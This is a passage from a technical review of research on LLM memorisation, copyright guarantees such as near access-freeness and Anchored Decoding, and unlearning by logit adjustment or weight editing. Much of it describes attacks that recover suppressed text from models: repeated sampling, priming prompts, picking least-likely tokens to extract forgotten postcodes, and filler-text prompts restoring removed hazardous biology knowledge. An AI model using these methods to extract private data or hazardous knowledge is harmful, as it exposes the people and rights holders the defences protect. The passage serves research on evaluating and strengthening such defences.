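A system doesn't necessarily copy when its guarantee is empty. To find out when copying begins, Vijayavallabh fine-tuned models to recite protected passages, paired each model with a safe one and raised k in steps. Vijayavallabh measured recall, the share of a passage's words that the output reproduces in nearly verbatim runs of at least 20 words, and set the start of copying at an average recall of 1%.

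Across nine pairs of models, copying began when k was between 0.88 and 1.17 times the passages' surprisal per token. With TinyComma and a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the surprisal was 3.24 nats per token and copying began at 2.87. This is roughly as expected, because outputting a memorised token uses up about as many nats as its surprisal under the safe model. But two attempts to predict the starting point more precisely failed. Changing only the training time of one memorising model moved its starting point from 0.88 to 1.35 times the surprisal, a wider range than across the nine pairs.

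None of this copying broke the guarantee. The responses in these tests were so long that the guarantee for a 50-token window stopped limiting copying once the per-token budget reached 0.08 to 0.17 times the surprisal per token. Vijayavallabh checked more than 100,000 outputs and found none that exceeded its budget.

So over a wide range of settings, the system copies little even though no proof rules out copying. At k = 3, recall from the fine-tuned Llama model was 1.2%, against about 49% for the model alone. It rose to 9.7% when the attacker asked for the passage in pieces and supplied the true text before each one. The reduction in copying that He and colleagues measured at the same setting also remains valid. The guarantee has to cover every system within K nats of the safe model, including one built to recite the book, and Anchored Decoding copies far less than the worst of these.

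The threshold result removes any assurance about books that nobody has tested, which was the main reason to want a proof. Despite the word "Provably" in their title, He and colleagues write that the bound doesn't certify non-infringement and that its practical meaning depends on the safe model being free of copyrighted text.

### Why a smaller budget is not enough

A small budget that doesn't grow with the response would remedy this, but the target model would have very little influence on the output. If the divergences at each step can add up to at most K on average, the expected number of steps with a divergence above ε is at most K/ε, because each of those steps uses more than ε of the budget.

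Keeping the probability of the median window below 1% under KL divergence requires a K of about 1.6 nats. The output can then differ from the safe model's by more than 1 nat at no more than 1.6 steps on average, however long the response is. In the earlier example, the word "lantern" alone needed 3.2 nats. So a per-token budget either grows with the response until it exceeds the surprisal of the passages it should protect, or stays so small that nearly every token comes from the safe model.

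Ordinary prose also uses up much of the budget, so there is little room in between. On everyday prompts, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct differed from TinyComma by an average of 0.857 nats per token, or about 171 nats over a full response, which is more than the 159.8 nats of the median window. A budget that lets the target model answer an ordinary question as it normally would is therefore large enough to allow 50 tokens of a novel.

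At k = 0.5, the guarantee still offers some protection, but a limit of 63% is weak. In Vijayavallabh's main test, a language model judge rated the output no better than the safe model's own. With the lower temperature and repetition penalty that He and colleagues use, the output was better than the safe model's when the target was the 8B model, but not reliably better when it was Llama 3.1 70B.

Vijayavallabh also built a version that avoids this dilemma by limiting the maximum divergence over every run of 50 tokens instead of over the whole response. A limit of 40 nats per run keeps the probability of the exact median window below about 10⁻⁵², given the text before it. At this limit, the system changes the target model's distribution at 38% of steps, and a model fine-tuned to recite the passages reproduced none of them nearly verbatim. With a limit of 125 nats, the system leaves the target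 model's output almost unchanged, but recall rises to 10.6%. This limit still makes the exact 50-token window extremely unlikely, but the recall measure counts runs of 20 words, which probably have a surprisal of only about 80 nats.

The windowed limit looks like the most promising repair. Vijayavallabh's main objection is that rights holders couldn't check what it guarantees about near-copies. No formula gives the probability of "any near-copy" under the safe model, so an auditor has to estimate it by sampling, and a limit of 40 nats would require more than 3 × e⁴⁰ samples, or about 7 × 10¹⁷. This makes the protection hard to audit, but not necessarily weak.

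### Choosing among drafts from the safe model

Vijayavallabh proposes an alternative that does not use the target model. The safe model writes n complete drafts, a scoring model rates them, and the user receives the one with the highest score.

A text can reach the user only if one of the n drafts is that text. The chance of this is at most n times the safe model's probability of writing it in a single draft. The maximum divergence is therefore at most log n, whatever the scoring rule or the length of the response. With 64 drafts, this bound is 4.16 nats, and the probability of the median window is at most 64 × e^(−159.8), or less than 10⁻⁶⁷. To show with 95% confidence that the risk of a near-copy is below 1% for one work and one prompt, an auditor would need 19,200 samples from the safe model with no near-copies among them.

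In the harshest test, a model that had memorised the passages selected the draft to which it assigned the highest probability. With up to 256 drafts, the output contained no near-verbatim copying from any of 100 passages. On 500 everyday prompts, a judge compared each output with the target model's own answer on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means equally good. Choosing the best of 64 drafts raised the score by 0.10 over a single draft. This judge was unreliable, giving the same verdict in only about a third of comparisons when the two texts swapped places, but a more consistent judge found a larger gain.

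The gain requires a lot of computation. On a server that runs only the safe model, generating 64 drafts takes 21.8 times as long as generating one response from Anchored Decoding with the 8B target. A user may still get an answer sooner if the server generates the drafts in parallel, because the large model doesn't have to run. When both methods used about the same amount of computation, the judge preferred Anchored Decoding.

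Selection also can't supply knowledge that the safe model lacks. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, selection scored 19.0%, compared with 61.8% for Anchored Decoding at k = 20, a setting at which the output is the target model's. In biographies, choosing among drafts did not make the claims more accurate than the safe model's usual ones.

Choosing among n drafts makes anything the safe model has memorised up to n times more likely to appear. When Vijayavallabh trained safe models on the protected passages, choosing among 64 drafts increased their copying by up to seven times. OLMo 2 13B, whose training data are public but include copyrighted text, reproduced parts of up to 6 of 50 passages in a screening test. The largest openly licensed model to pass the test was Comma 7B, which is far weaker than current commercial models.

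Even a budget of 4.16 nats is too large to guarantee anything about many very short texts, such as names and dates. It equals or exceeds the surprisal of 35% of the TriviaQA answers.

### Many queries

These guarantees apply to each response separately, but a user can request more than one. If each response has a budget of K, m responses have a combined budget of mK. The combined budget exceeds the surprisal of the median window after two responses for Anchored Decoding at k = 0.5, and after 39 responses for 64 drafts.

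Using up the budget this way would require a scoring model that helps the user extract the text. A scorer that has never seen the protected work or the user's prompt should be unable to do that. But when Vijayavallabh used Comma 7B as such a scorer, the gain in quality fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and the second judge found no reliable gain.

Aloni Cohen proves in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that repeated queries can completely defeat near access-freeness, however small the budget for each response. The proof uses a safe model that outputs only random bits and a second model that has stored its training data as a string of bits. A user can ask the second model for the bit at any position in the string. If it always returns the correct bit, it gives that bit probability 1, while the safe model gives it probability 1/2, so the divergence is one bit. A user who asks for every position recovers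 the whole dataset.

A smaller budget only slows this down. With a budget of 0.1 bits, the model can return the correct bit with a probability of 2^(0.1 − 1), or about 0.536, which is slightly better than chance. If the user asks for the same position 5,000 times and takes the more common answer, that answer has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong.

### Copying from a description

Cohen's second construction needs only one query, and the prompt contains none of the protected wording. The training method stores each work under a description of its ideas, which copyright doesn't protect. When a prompt matches a description, the model outputs the stored work. For example, a request for rhyming advice about getting through life could return *Oh, the Places You'll Go!*

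Vyas and colleagues' minimum rule can still produce a model that always outputs the protected work. This happens if the model trained on the half of the data containing the work gives it a probability of 1 and every other text 0, while the other model gives the work some tiny probability. The rule takes the smaller of the two probabilities for each text, which is zero for everything except the work. Rescaling then raises the work's probability to 1.

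This doesn't contradict Vyas and colleagues' theorem, because the theorem's budget depends on the prompt. The total variation distance between the two models here is 1 minus the tiny probability, so the budget equals the work's surprisal under the model that never saw it. That is the threshold at which the guarantee no longer limits the probability of reproducing the work. Cohen calls such training methods "tainted", because they let someone who knows nothing about the wording of the training data copy it, and argues that any meaningful definition of copyright protection should exclude them.

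Nobody would deliberately train a commercial model this way, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still be useful in many natural settings. Some evidence of the same weakness in practice comes from VA3, an attack on image generators by Xiang Li, Qianli Shen and Kenji Kawaguchi that starts from a short description of a protected image. A single attempt with the image's original caption produced an infringing picture 0.40% of the time. Generating many pictures and keeping the closest raised this to 13.64%, and specially written prompts raised it further, to 77.36%. But Cohen notes that the defence VA3 attacked differed from the one Vyas and colleagues had analysed, so the original proof may not cover it.

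### The legal argument and the clean room

The legal reasoning behind near access-freeness is also disputed. The legal scholars Katherine Lee, A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann object, and Cohen agrees, that a defendant who copied a work can't escape liability by showing that the same text might have come from somewhere else. If the target model trained on the work, its users had access to the work through the model, regardless of how the safe model would have behaved. A divergence budget can then help only by making similar outputs unlikely, so its failure to limit the probability of a particular passage matters more.

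Cohen proposes a definition that covers everything a user does with a model, over any number of prompts. It is named after clean-room design, in which engineers build a compatible product from a description without seeing the original. If a user would copy with probability at most β when using a model trained without the protected work, the definition requires that the same user copies with probability at most κ when using the real model.

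Differential privacy can meet this requirement. It adds randomness to training so that including or leaving out any one item changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of about e^ε. If the training data give access to N protected works, the guarantee is roughly

κ = e^ε × N × β

With ε = 5 and 200,000 works, a user who accepts a 10% risk of copying has to keep β below about 3 × 10⁻⁹. The paper gives 10⁻⁶ for this example, which doesn't follow from its formula. Cohen guesses that a conscientious user could achieve a β of 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹, but nobody can check what β a given user achieves.

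The proof also requires that at most one item in the training data derives from each protected work, counting quotations and parodies as well as copies. Cohen calls this hopeless for the data that large models train on, but feasible for fine-tuning on tens of thousands of items. Because the protection comes from the training process, a developer can't add it to a finished model by adjusting its logits.

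## Whether the memorised text is removed or only hidden

Anyone who can run the target model without the adjustment can still recover the memorised text. Some researchers therefore conclude that adjusting logits suppresses the text rather than unlearning it. Others reply that users of a commercial service see only the adjusted output, and that methods which edit the weights also often leave the text recoverable.

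### The argument that logit methods only mask

In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026), Hu, Tian and colleagues describe a language model as three parts: a step that can modify the prompt, the network itself, and a rule for choosing tokens from the network's logits. ULD changes only the last part, so an auditor who can replace parts can recover the original model by restoring ordinary greedy decoding. The information, they write, was "never removed—only masked". They add that such methods don't satisfy the right to erasure in European data protection law, but they offer no legal argument.

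They ran no experiments on logit methods because they consider the result obvious, and they are right about the weights, which these methods leave unchanged. The same reasoning applies to MemFree, R-CAD, EASE, Anchored Decoding and the undistilled form of Divergence Decoding. It doesn't apply to one of their own examples, *Who's Harry Potter?*, because that method ends by changing the weights.

Hu and colleagues also define the goal of unlearning as matching the retrained model's behaviour, and they use "model" to mean all three parts together. A perfectly adjusted system would meet that goal. It would fail only their audit, in which the auditor may separate the parts.

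Developers of methods that leave the weights unchanged mostly concede that the memorised text is still stored there. Cong and colleagues state that they don't claim EASE removes anything from the weights. Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, say the same of GUARD-IT, which changes a model's internal activations instead of its logits. They intend it for services that keep their weights private.

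Turani and colleagues instead distinguish between withholding an answer and changing its probability. They compared GUARD-IT with a control that detected the same questions but only added an instruction to refuse. When 1% of the TOFU authors were to be forgotten, the answers about them scored 0.80 on ROUGE under the control and 0.50 under GUARD-IT. TOFU's statistical test found a significant difference from a retrained model for the control (p = 0.003) but not for GUARD-IT (p = 0.77). With 5% of the authors, it found a significant difference for both. By this standard, a method that moves the whole distribution toward the retrained model's is closer to unlearning than MemFree, which deletes one candidate and leaves the rest unchanged.

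Merchant and Levy go further and argue that in many practical cases changing the weights is unnecessary and does more harm to the model. One reason they give is that deletion requests come too often for weight editing to keep up. Their test of repeated requests gives this little support, because all but one of the methods performed within the margin of error of each other.

### Three kinds of access

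How much protection a logit method gives depends on what the person trying to recover the text can reach.

| Access | What the person can do | Protection that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Text output only | Ask, reword and repeat questions | As much as the adjusted distribution gives |
| Adjusted logits | Also see the probabilities of tokens the system rarely or never outputs | Little is lost if the distribution matches the retrained model's, but suppressing too much can reveal the text |
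| Weights | Run the target model without the adjustment | None |

The operator always has the third kind of access, and so does anyone who steals the weights. The objection is therefore strongest for deletion requests, where the complaint may be that the company still holds the data at all. A novelist who only wants a chatbot to stop reciting a book has less reason to care, as long as the weights stay private.

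### Asking the same question many times

A user with text-only access can ask the same question repeatedly. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) measure the expected score of the most revealing of k responses to one question. If each response is scored only as a leak or not, this is the chance of at least one leak in k attempts. They drew 200 responses per question and averaged the highest score over every possible selection of k responses. For example, if 10 of the 200 leak, a random selection of 16 has a 57% chance of including at least one leak.

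The table shows their results on TOFU with Llama 3.2 1B. A response counts as a leak if another language model judges that the correct answer follows from it. All the unlearning methods in the table change the weights.

| Model | 1 response | 16 responses | 128 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.886 |
| Retrained model | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.622 |
| Gradient difference | 0.261 | 0.653 | 0.835 |
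| NPO | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.373 | 0.552 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.041 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting. But the retrained model, which never saw the answers, also gives at least one correct answer in 128 attempts for 62% of questions, presumably by guessing. Only the excess over that figure is evidence of memory, and for NPO the excess is 12 percentage points. Their own method, RULE, repeatedly samples the model during training and adds any leaked answers to the forget set. The resulting model leaks far less than the retrained model, so RULE suppresses correct guesses as well.

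They also explain why repetition works. Once sampling picks the first revealing token, the model continues the forgotten answer with high confidence. A logit method should handle this better because it also corrects every later token, and an auxiliary model that has memorised the answer also becomes more confident after the first revealing token. How well this works still depends on the steering strength.

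Sampling settings also affect leakage. When Reisizadeh and colleagues restricted sampling to the most probable tokens that together reach 20% of the probability, leakage on TOFU hardly grew with the number of attempts, even at a high temperature. An operator who returns only text can fix this setting, but the output will be less varied.

Merchant and Levy ran the Leak@k test on Divergence Decoding. The distilled version, in which the target model has learned to imitate the corrected output, matched the retrained model. They describe the linear and rank-based versions, which adjust logits during generation, as competitive. They plot these results without listing the numbers, so any remaining gap is hard to measure. The distilled model's memorisation score on TOFU, 0.51, is also close to the retrained model's 0.53. Leak@k repeats a fixed set of questions, so it tests whether repeated asking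 brings out the text more than whether clever prompts do.

### Reminding the model of what it forgot

Cong and colleagues tried prompts designed to bring the forgotten content back, using the 40 questions about the two TOFU authors in the smallest forget set. In one test, the prompt began with two other questions about the same author and their correct answers. In the other, the user supplied two true facts about the author earlier in the conversation. The table shows overlap with the forgotten answer, measured by ROUGE and by the share of four-word sequences in common.

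| Model | Primed prompt, ROUGE | Primed prompt, four-word overlap | Conversation, ROUGE | Conversation, four-word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.509 | 0.224 | 0.529 | 0.244 |
| Retrained model | 0.411 | 0.104 | 0.429 | 0.120 |
| SimNPO | 0.486 | 0.196 | 0.544 | 0.248 |
| NPO | 0.312 | 0.023 | 0.266 | 0.020 |
| ULD | 0.268 | 0.025 | 0.267 | 0.021 |
| EASE | 0.238 | 0.005 | 0.251 | 0.007 |

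SimNPO changes the weights, yet after one reminder it leaked about as much as the original model. Cong and colleagues conclude from this that unlearning by gradient training is brittle, while logit subtraction holds up whatever form the prompt takes. Their table doesn't support such a broad contrast, because NPO also trains the weights and did about as well as ULD. The comparison also covers only two authors, so small differences mean little.

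EASE and ULD also leaked much less than the retrained model, which can reuse the wording and facts in the prompt. Text-only users therefore got little from EASE or ULD, but neither method reproduced the behaviour of a model that was never trained on the authors.

Overlap scores can miss partial leaks. In one of Cong and colleagues' examples, a reworded question asks for the name of a leadership writer born in Taipei, and the forgotten answer is Hsiao Yun-Hwa. NPO and SimNPO output the full name. ULD outputs "Hsiao Lin-Ying", which keeps the surname, and EASE outputs "Chien-Ming Lin", close to the retrained model's answer, "Chien-Ming Li". In a broader test of 200 questions, a language model rated how much each response differed in meaning from the forgotten answer, from 0 for identical to 5 for completely different. EASE scored 4.4 and the retrained model 4.6, but ULD scored 3.0, close to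 NPO's 2.8.

### What logits can give away

Hu and colleagues' experiments show how much more a person can learn from a model's logits than from its text. They invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, blood type, postcode and social insurance number, and fine-tuned DeepSeek 7B until it answered every question about them correctly. Then they used five standard methods to edit the weights to make the model forget one kind of detail about a few of these people.

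A model edited by gradient ascent, with a penalty for changing its output on retained data, produced meaningless strings of digits when asked for a forgotten postcode, and it scored 100% for forgetting. Hu and colleagues then gave it the opening words of the answer. At each position they considered only letters or only digits, as the postcode format required, and took the least likely one. This recovered 97% of the forgotten postcodes, because training had moved the correct characters to the bottom of the model's ranking, where they were still easy to find.

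The 97% probably refers to characters, not whole postcodes, because the study scores each postcode by its share of wrong characters. The forget set also contained only five people's postcodes. But when Hu and colleagues applied the same procedure to a model retrained without the forget set, the results stayed around chance level, so the edited weights must still have held the information. With gradient difference, a related method, longer training made the model appear to forget more, although the procedure recovered increasing amounts of the information.

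Training the model to answer "I don't know" hid the details in another way. The right answer stayed near the top of the ranking, behind the refusal. When Hu and colleagues allowed only valid characters and took the most likely ones, the average error for years of birth dropped from 0.82 to 0.03, on a scale where 0 means every year was right. For social insurance numbers, it dropped only from 0.53 to 0.33. NPO resisted recovery better, although a wider search for postcodes still came closer to the truth than the same number of random guesses. Some settings with high learning rates prevented recovery, but they also badly damaged the rest of the model's knowledge.

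A logit method that subtracts too much could reveal the memorised text in the same way. Suppose the next character is a digit of someone's phone number. The target model gives the right digit a probability of 0.91 and each of the other nine 0.01. An auxiliary model that has memorised the number gives the right digit 0.991 and each of the others 0.001. With ULD's formula and α = 0.75, the right digit falls to about 0.05 and each of the others rises to about 0.105. A model that had never seen the number would give every digit about 0.10. The right digit is now the least likely of the ten, so anyone who can see the adjusted logits can identify it. A user who sees only the text would need many samples to notice that one digit comes up about half as often as each of the others.

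This example is invented, and Hu and colleagues didn't test adjusted logits, but it shows why matching the retrained model is safer than suppressing as much as possible. If Divergence Decoding matched that model and gave each of the ten digits a probability of 0.10, nobody could learn anything about the number from its logits. An operator who can't be sure of such a close match has good reason to return only text.

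### Other ways to undo weight editing

Sometimes a different prompt is enough to recover knowledge that seemed to have been removed. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested eight weight-editing methods intended to remove hazardous knowledge of biology in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*. The unedited Zephyr 7B answered 66.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%. A method called ELM cut this to about 30%, but adding irrelevant filler text before the question raised it to 57.3%, recovering about three quarters of the loss.

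None of the other seven methods showed a comparable recovery. Four of them had also damaged the model's general abilities, which may partly explain this. RMU, which scrambles the model's internal activations on the unwanted subject, kept general abilities largely intact, and classifiers trained on those activations couldn't find the answers either. So weight editing can hide knowledge from tests that recover it after other methods, though passing these particular tests doesn't prove that the knowledge was removed.

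Jang and colleagues found that logits revealed little more than the text output did, which seems to contradict Hu and colleagues. Unlike Hu and colleagues, they looked only for the highest-scoring of the four options, so they would have missed an answer that training had given the lowest score. The two teams also tested mostly different methods, on different kinds of knowledge.

Someone who holds the weights can also train the model further. Hu and colleagues cite several studies, including the one by Lynch and colleagues, in which fine-tuning on the forget set or related data made forgotten knowledge resurface. Jang and colleagues cite work by Doshi and Stickland (2024) in which fine-tuning on unrelated data could also reverse unlearning. People routinely fine-tune open models for their own purposes, so someone could reverse unlearning this way without intending to.

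The evidence on quantisation is mixed. Quantisation rounds a model's weights to lower precision to save memory, which can cancel the small changes that an unlearning method made. Hu and colleagues cite earlier research in which quantisation partly restored forgotten knowledge, but in their own tests on private details, rounding to four bits recovered almost nothing by itself. For gradient ascent with the penalty, the error on years of birth stayed at 0.85. Choosing the least likely digits lowered the error to 0.07 without rounding but only to 0.33 with rounding, so rounding made recovery harder in this case.

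These findings weaken the claim that editing weights is real unlearning and adjusting logits is not. But once the weights are public, editing still makes the text harder to recover, because recovery then takes some skill and may fail, while recovering it from an unedited model requires no skill.

### What distillation changes

The easiest way around a logit method is to run the model without the adjustment, and distillation removes that option. A company that distils Divergence Decoding into the target model can release the new weights alone, with no separate adjustment to leave out. It can also delete the original model and the auxiliary model that memorised the text. In Hu and colleagues' terms, the network itself has changed, so the distilled model belongs with the weight-editing methods and needs the same audit.

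There is reason to expect distillation to do better than gradient ascent in such an audit. It has a natural stopping point, so the right token shouldn't end up conspicuously at the bottom of the ranking. It also changes the probabilities of the answer's own tokens, whereas refusal training mainly teaches the model to put a refusal before them. The answer should therefore be harder to recover after distillation than after refusal training by blocking the refusal.

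Merchant and Levy argue that distillation is more than a superficial patch, because the training signal reaches every layer and is strongest in the middle ones. But they measured that signal before updating any weights, so it indicates where training would act on the model but not what would remain in it afterwards. Their Leak@k result is better evidence, though it concerns only the text the model produces.

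They don't report trying to recover forgotten answers from the distilled model's logits or activations, or testing whether quantisation or further fine-tuning brings the answers back. Fine-tuning would probably be the most informative test, because the distilled model started from weights that had memorised the text. Researchers could briefly train both the distilled and the retrained model on part of the forget set, then test them on the rest. If only the distilled model recovered those answers, the text would still be in the distilled model's weights.

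## Which tokens, layers and weights carry memorised text

Even when a text is clearly still in a model's weights, it is hard to say where. The difference between two models' outputs shows at which tokens of a passage memorisation affects the output. Some researchers also treat it as a guide to where the passage is stored, but finding that out requires measuring or changing the network itself, and researchers who have done so disagree.

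### A likelihood ratio for every token

Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, score each token of a training passage with

ω = log P(token under the target model) − log P(token under the reference model)

where both models see the true text before the token. The reference model should know the same kind of text but have seen the passage less often, or never. ω is the logit difference from the general formula, computed only for the token that actually comes next. Added up over a passage, it equals the passage's surprisal under the reference model minus its surprisal under the target.

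In their example, the training data contain "Alice's phone number is 555-0142". Both models give "is" a high probability after "phone number". If the target gives it 0.97 and the reference 0.95, ω is only 0.02. If the target gives each digit 0.95 and the reference gives it 0.10, ω is 2.25 per digit, or 15.8 over all seven. The target gives "is" and the digits similar probabilities, so those probabilities alone wouldn't show which tokens it had memorised.

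Zhang and colleagues computed ω at 1.72 million positions, in twelve combinations of model and dataset. The 10% of positions with the highest values held between 30% and 89% of the total positive signal. The lower end is unremarkable, because the top tenth of values in an exponential distribution holds 33% of the total. At the upper end, a few tokens account for nearly all of the target's advantage.

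Between 47% and 94% of positions had a positive value, but most of these values were very small. They were also scattered, with runs averaging only 1.64 tokens in a Qwen3 model fine-tuned on school maths problems. Even when a model recites a passage as one continuous block, the comparison with a reference model may show only isolated positive values, because both models can predict many of the tokens in between.

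### Checking the ratio against known exposure

To test whether ω reflects exposure to a text, Zhang and colleagues planted sequences in training data. They compared training runs with and without the sequences, using the same random seed, and measured how much including a sequence raised the probability of each of its tokens. They then checked whether ω identified the 10% of token positions where the probability rose most.

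The result is an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the chance that a random position from the top tenth has a higher ω than a random position from the rest. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

ω predicted the measured gain with an AUROC of 0.99, but this test is nearly circular, since both quantities compare a model that saw the text with one that saw less of it. A more informative test used ω from a pair of Pythia models with 2.8 billion parameters to predict gains measured independently on Pythia 6.9B. The AUROC was 0.95, while the target's confidence alone scored 0.48, no better than guessing. On ordinary text from the Pile, tokens with a positive ω were 7.7 times as likely as the others to fall within a 20-token stretch that the model reproduced verbatim.

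How well the ratio works depends heavily on the reference model. In one test, it separated memorised sequences from others perfectly when the reference had never seen them, even if the reference had trained on entirely different data. When the reference was a copy of the target with only random noise added to its weights, the AUROC was 0.58. In another test, the AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.49 as the reference saw more of the passages. Anchored Decoding has the same weakness when its safe model has memorised a protected passage.

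Zhang and colleagues warn that a single high ω may reflect legitimate learning. For example, a model trained on a worked maths problem may have learned how to solve it, and so would predict the answer better in any wording. ω can also rise because the two models differ in size or because the reference model has forgotten the text. They therefore treat positions with high ω as candidates for memorised text, and judge a method by whether the model still recites whole passages.

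One of their experiments suggests that recitation depends little on any single token. They intervened at one token in each of 111 passages that the model recites, and classed 76% of the outcomes as redundant and only 4%, or about four passages, as critical to the verbatim copy. This fits what Ippolito and colleagues saw with MemFree, where the model changed one word and then returned to the passage.

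### Where copying shows up in a continuation

He and colleagues compared the whole next-token distributions of Llama 3.1 70B and TinyComma, the safe model, instead of looking at one token. They gave Llama 180 prompts of each of three kinds: excerpts from protected novels, requests for biographies, and story prompts posted on Reddit after Llama's training cutoff. The Reddit prompts were a control, because they resemble the novels in style but Llama can't have memorised them. Llama continued each prompt for 50 tokens, and at every step the researchers measured the KL divergence of its distribution from TinyComma's.

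The divergences were larger on the novels than on either of the other two sets, and the gap was widest among the most extreme values. The novels being fiction therefore doesn't explain the result. But the three distributions overlap, so a single high divergence doesn't prove that the model is reciting, though a run of very high values is much better evidence.

Copying started early in the output, whether the measure was any overlap with the novel or only longer overlaps. This is the reason for Anchored Decoding's prefix debt. The prompt is the text just before the passage, so the output is most likely to follow the novel at the start. Once the output departs from the novel, the text so far no longer matches anything the model saw in training. Early copying therefore doesn't mean that models memorise the openings of passages best.

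In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) found that recitation also depends on where the prompt appeared in the training window. They trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters from scratch on web pages and out-of-copyright books, in windows of 8,192 tokens. The models recited best when the prompt was the very beginning of a window. Given the first 50 tokens, the 8B model reproduced the next 8,000 exactly for 248 of the 500 passages it had seen 128 times.

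When the prompt started even 64 tokens into the window, the models needed longer prompts to recite much, and they never did as well as from the beginning. Xu and colleagues think models use the first tokens of the window as a cue for retrieving the rest. They suggest placing sensitive text deeper in the window during training, which made it harder to extract. An auditor's prompt taken from the middle of a passage can therefore fail even if the model can recite the whole passage.

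### Why outputs can't show where text is stored

All of these measurements use only the models' outputs. Logits are the end result of every layer, and many different networks can produce the same ones. For example, reordering the neurons in a layer and rearranging the connecting weights to match doesn't change the output. Two networks could also produce identical logits, giving "lantern" a probability of 0.90, when one holds the phrase in a few neurons and the other holds it in small contributions from every layer. Every ratio and divergence computed from those logits would be the same for both networks.

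The trigram test supports the same point, because Merchant and Levy could pick out verbatim text with tables of token counts, which have no layers. A logit difference works as a detector however either model computes its scores.

Finding where a language model stores memorised text requires access to its internals. In each layer, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward block then processes each token's information separately. Researchers have measured activity in both parts and changed them to see whether the model stops reciting memorised text.

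### Gradients during distillation

Merchant and Levy found that the training signal for distillation is strongest in the middle layers. This signal is a gradient, which measures how much a small change to each weight would alter the gap between the target's output and the corrected output. They note that earlier research suggests models often store facts in those layers.

The gradients don't show where the forgotten text was stored. A gradient is large where a small change has a large effect on the output, and that can be in a part of the network that only passes the information on. Middle layers might also have the largest gradients for any text, so linking them to the forget set in particular would require comparing these gradients with those from ordinary text.

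### Starting a recitation and continuing it

Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, looked for the connections a model needs to recite memorised text. They used GPT-Neo 125M, a very small model, and 4,047 Wikipedia passages that it continues perfectly for 50 tokens.

Lasy and colleagues used pairs of similar prompts, one that leads to recitation and one that doesn't. If copying the activations on a connection from one prompt's run into the other's changes the output, that connection matters. Testing every connection separately would take too long, so they estimated the effects from gradients. They then searched for the smallest set of connections, called a circuit, that reproduced at least 85% of the full effect.

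One study shortened each prompt until the model's continuation no longer matched the original, to find where recitation starts. It looked for one circuit that starts the recitation at that point and another that continues it after the first memorised token. The starting circuit has 141 connections out of about 32,500, and the continuing circuit has 14.

The starting circuit also controls recitations that are already under way. When Lasy and colleagues replaced the activations on its 141 connections, the model produced the memorised next token in 12% of cases, down from 97%. The 14-connection circuit had much less effect on whether a recitation started. On other kinds of text, however, replacing its activations cut the share of memorised next tokens from 90.5% to 4.5% for web pages and from 77.6% to 10.2% for computer code. Replacing activations was far less successful at making the model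 recite.

Lasy and colleagues suggest that a small circuit triggers recitation, while the memorised text is spread through the model. If so, disrupting that circuit would be easier than removing the text.

These results warrant caution, partly because the researchers tested only one small model. When they replaced activations with zeros or averages instead of values from the matching prompt, the circuits no longer accounted for the behaviour, so the results may depend on how they built the pairs. Many of their examples are also short, formulaic biographies of athletes, such as a sentence calling someone a Polish weightlifter followed by "He competed". A model can complete much of that from the format alone, which it can't do with a page of a novel.

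### Guessed text and recalled text

Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) study that difference in *Guess or Recall?*. They used 64-token passages from the Pile that Pythia models complete exactly when given the first half. An earlier scheme sorted such passages into those repeated often in training, those that follow a template, and the rest. Dentan and colleagues asked whether these categories match any difference inside the model.

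They trained small image-recognition networks to identify a passage's category from the model's attention weights, which indicate how strongly each token draws on each earlier one. If two categories involve different processing, the classifier should be able to tell them apart. They compared 54 schemes by their F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, on each scheme's worst category. The earlier scheme scored 64.7%. The best one scored 89.0% and has three categories:

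- **Guessed** passages have an ending that is largely predictable from the prompt, for example because it continues a repeated pattern.
- **Recalled** passages are all the others that the model reproduces.
- **Non-memorised** passages are those that it doesn't reproduce.

Three categories are easier to get right than four, but the three-category scheme still performed much better after an adjustment for this. Splitting the recalled passages by how often they occur in the training data didn't help. Repetition makes memorisation more likely but doesn't seem to produce a different pattern of attention.

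In Pythia 12B, which has 36 layers, the attention patterns that identify guessed passages are strongest in the lower layers, peaking at layer 6. They link tokens in the ending to matching tokens in the prompt. The patterns that identify recalled passages are in the last few layers and link each token to the few just before it. For passages that the model doesn't reproduce, the middle layers matter most.

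This may resolve a disagreement between two earlier studies about which layers carry memorised text. Niklas Stoehr and colleagues (2024) traced memorisation to an attention head in a low layer. Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025) reduced it, with little loss of general ability, by switching off attention in the highest layers. Dentan and colleagues found that 54% of the passages in the first study were code, which is easy to guess because its format is strict, so each study may be right about a different kind of text.

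A capable reference model should also guess the passages that the original model guesses, so the two models' logits on them should differ little and logit subtraction should have little effect. This is the right result if the aim is to match a retrained model, which could also guess them.

Dentan and colleagues' evidence is indirect, because they interpreted classifiers trained on attention weights and didn't switch off any part of the model. They also left out the feed-forward blocks and studied only one family of models.

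### Low-curvature weights

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) directly edits the weights of the feed-forward blocks. It treats a change to a weight matrix as a step in some direction. The curvature of a direction is how sharply the loss rises as the weights move along it.

For a single memorised passage, some directions have very high curvature, because even a slight change along them disrupts the recitation. But these directions differ between passages, so they look almost flat when curvature is averaged over many passages, while directions that many texts share keep a higher average. For example, a direction with a curvature of 1,000 for one passage in a million and zero for the rest averages 0.001, whereas a direction with a curvature of 1 for every passage averages 1.

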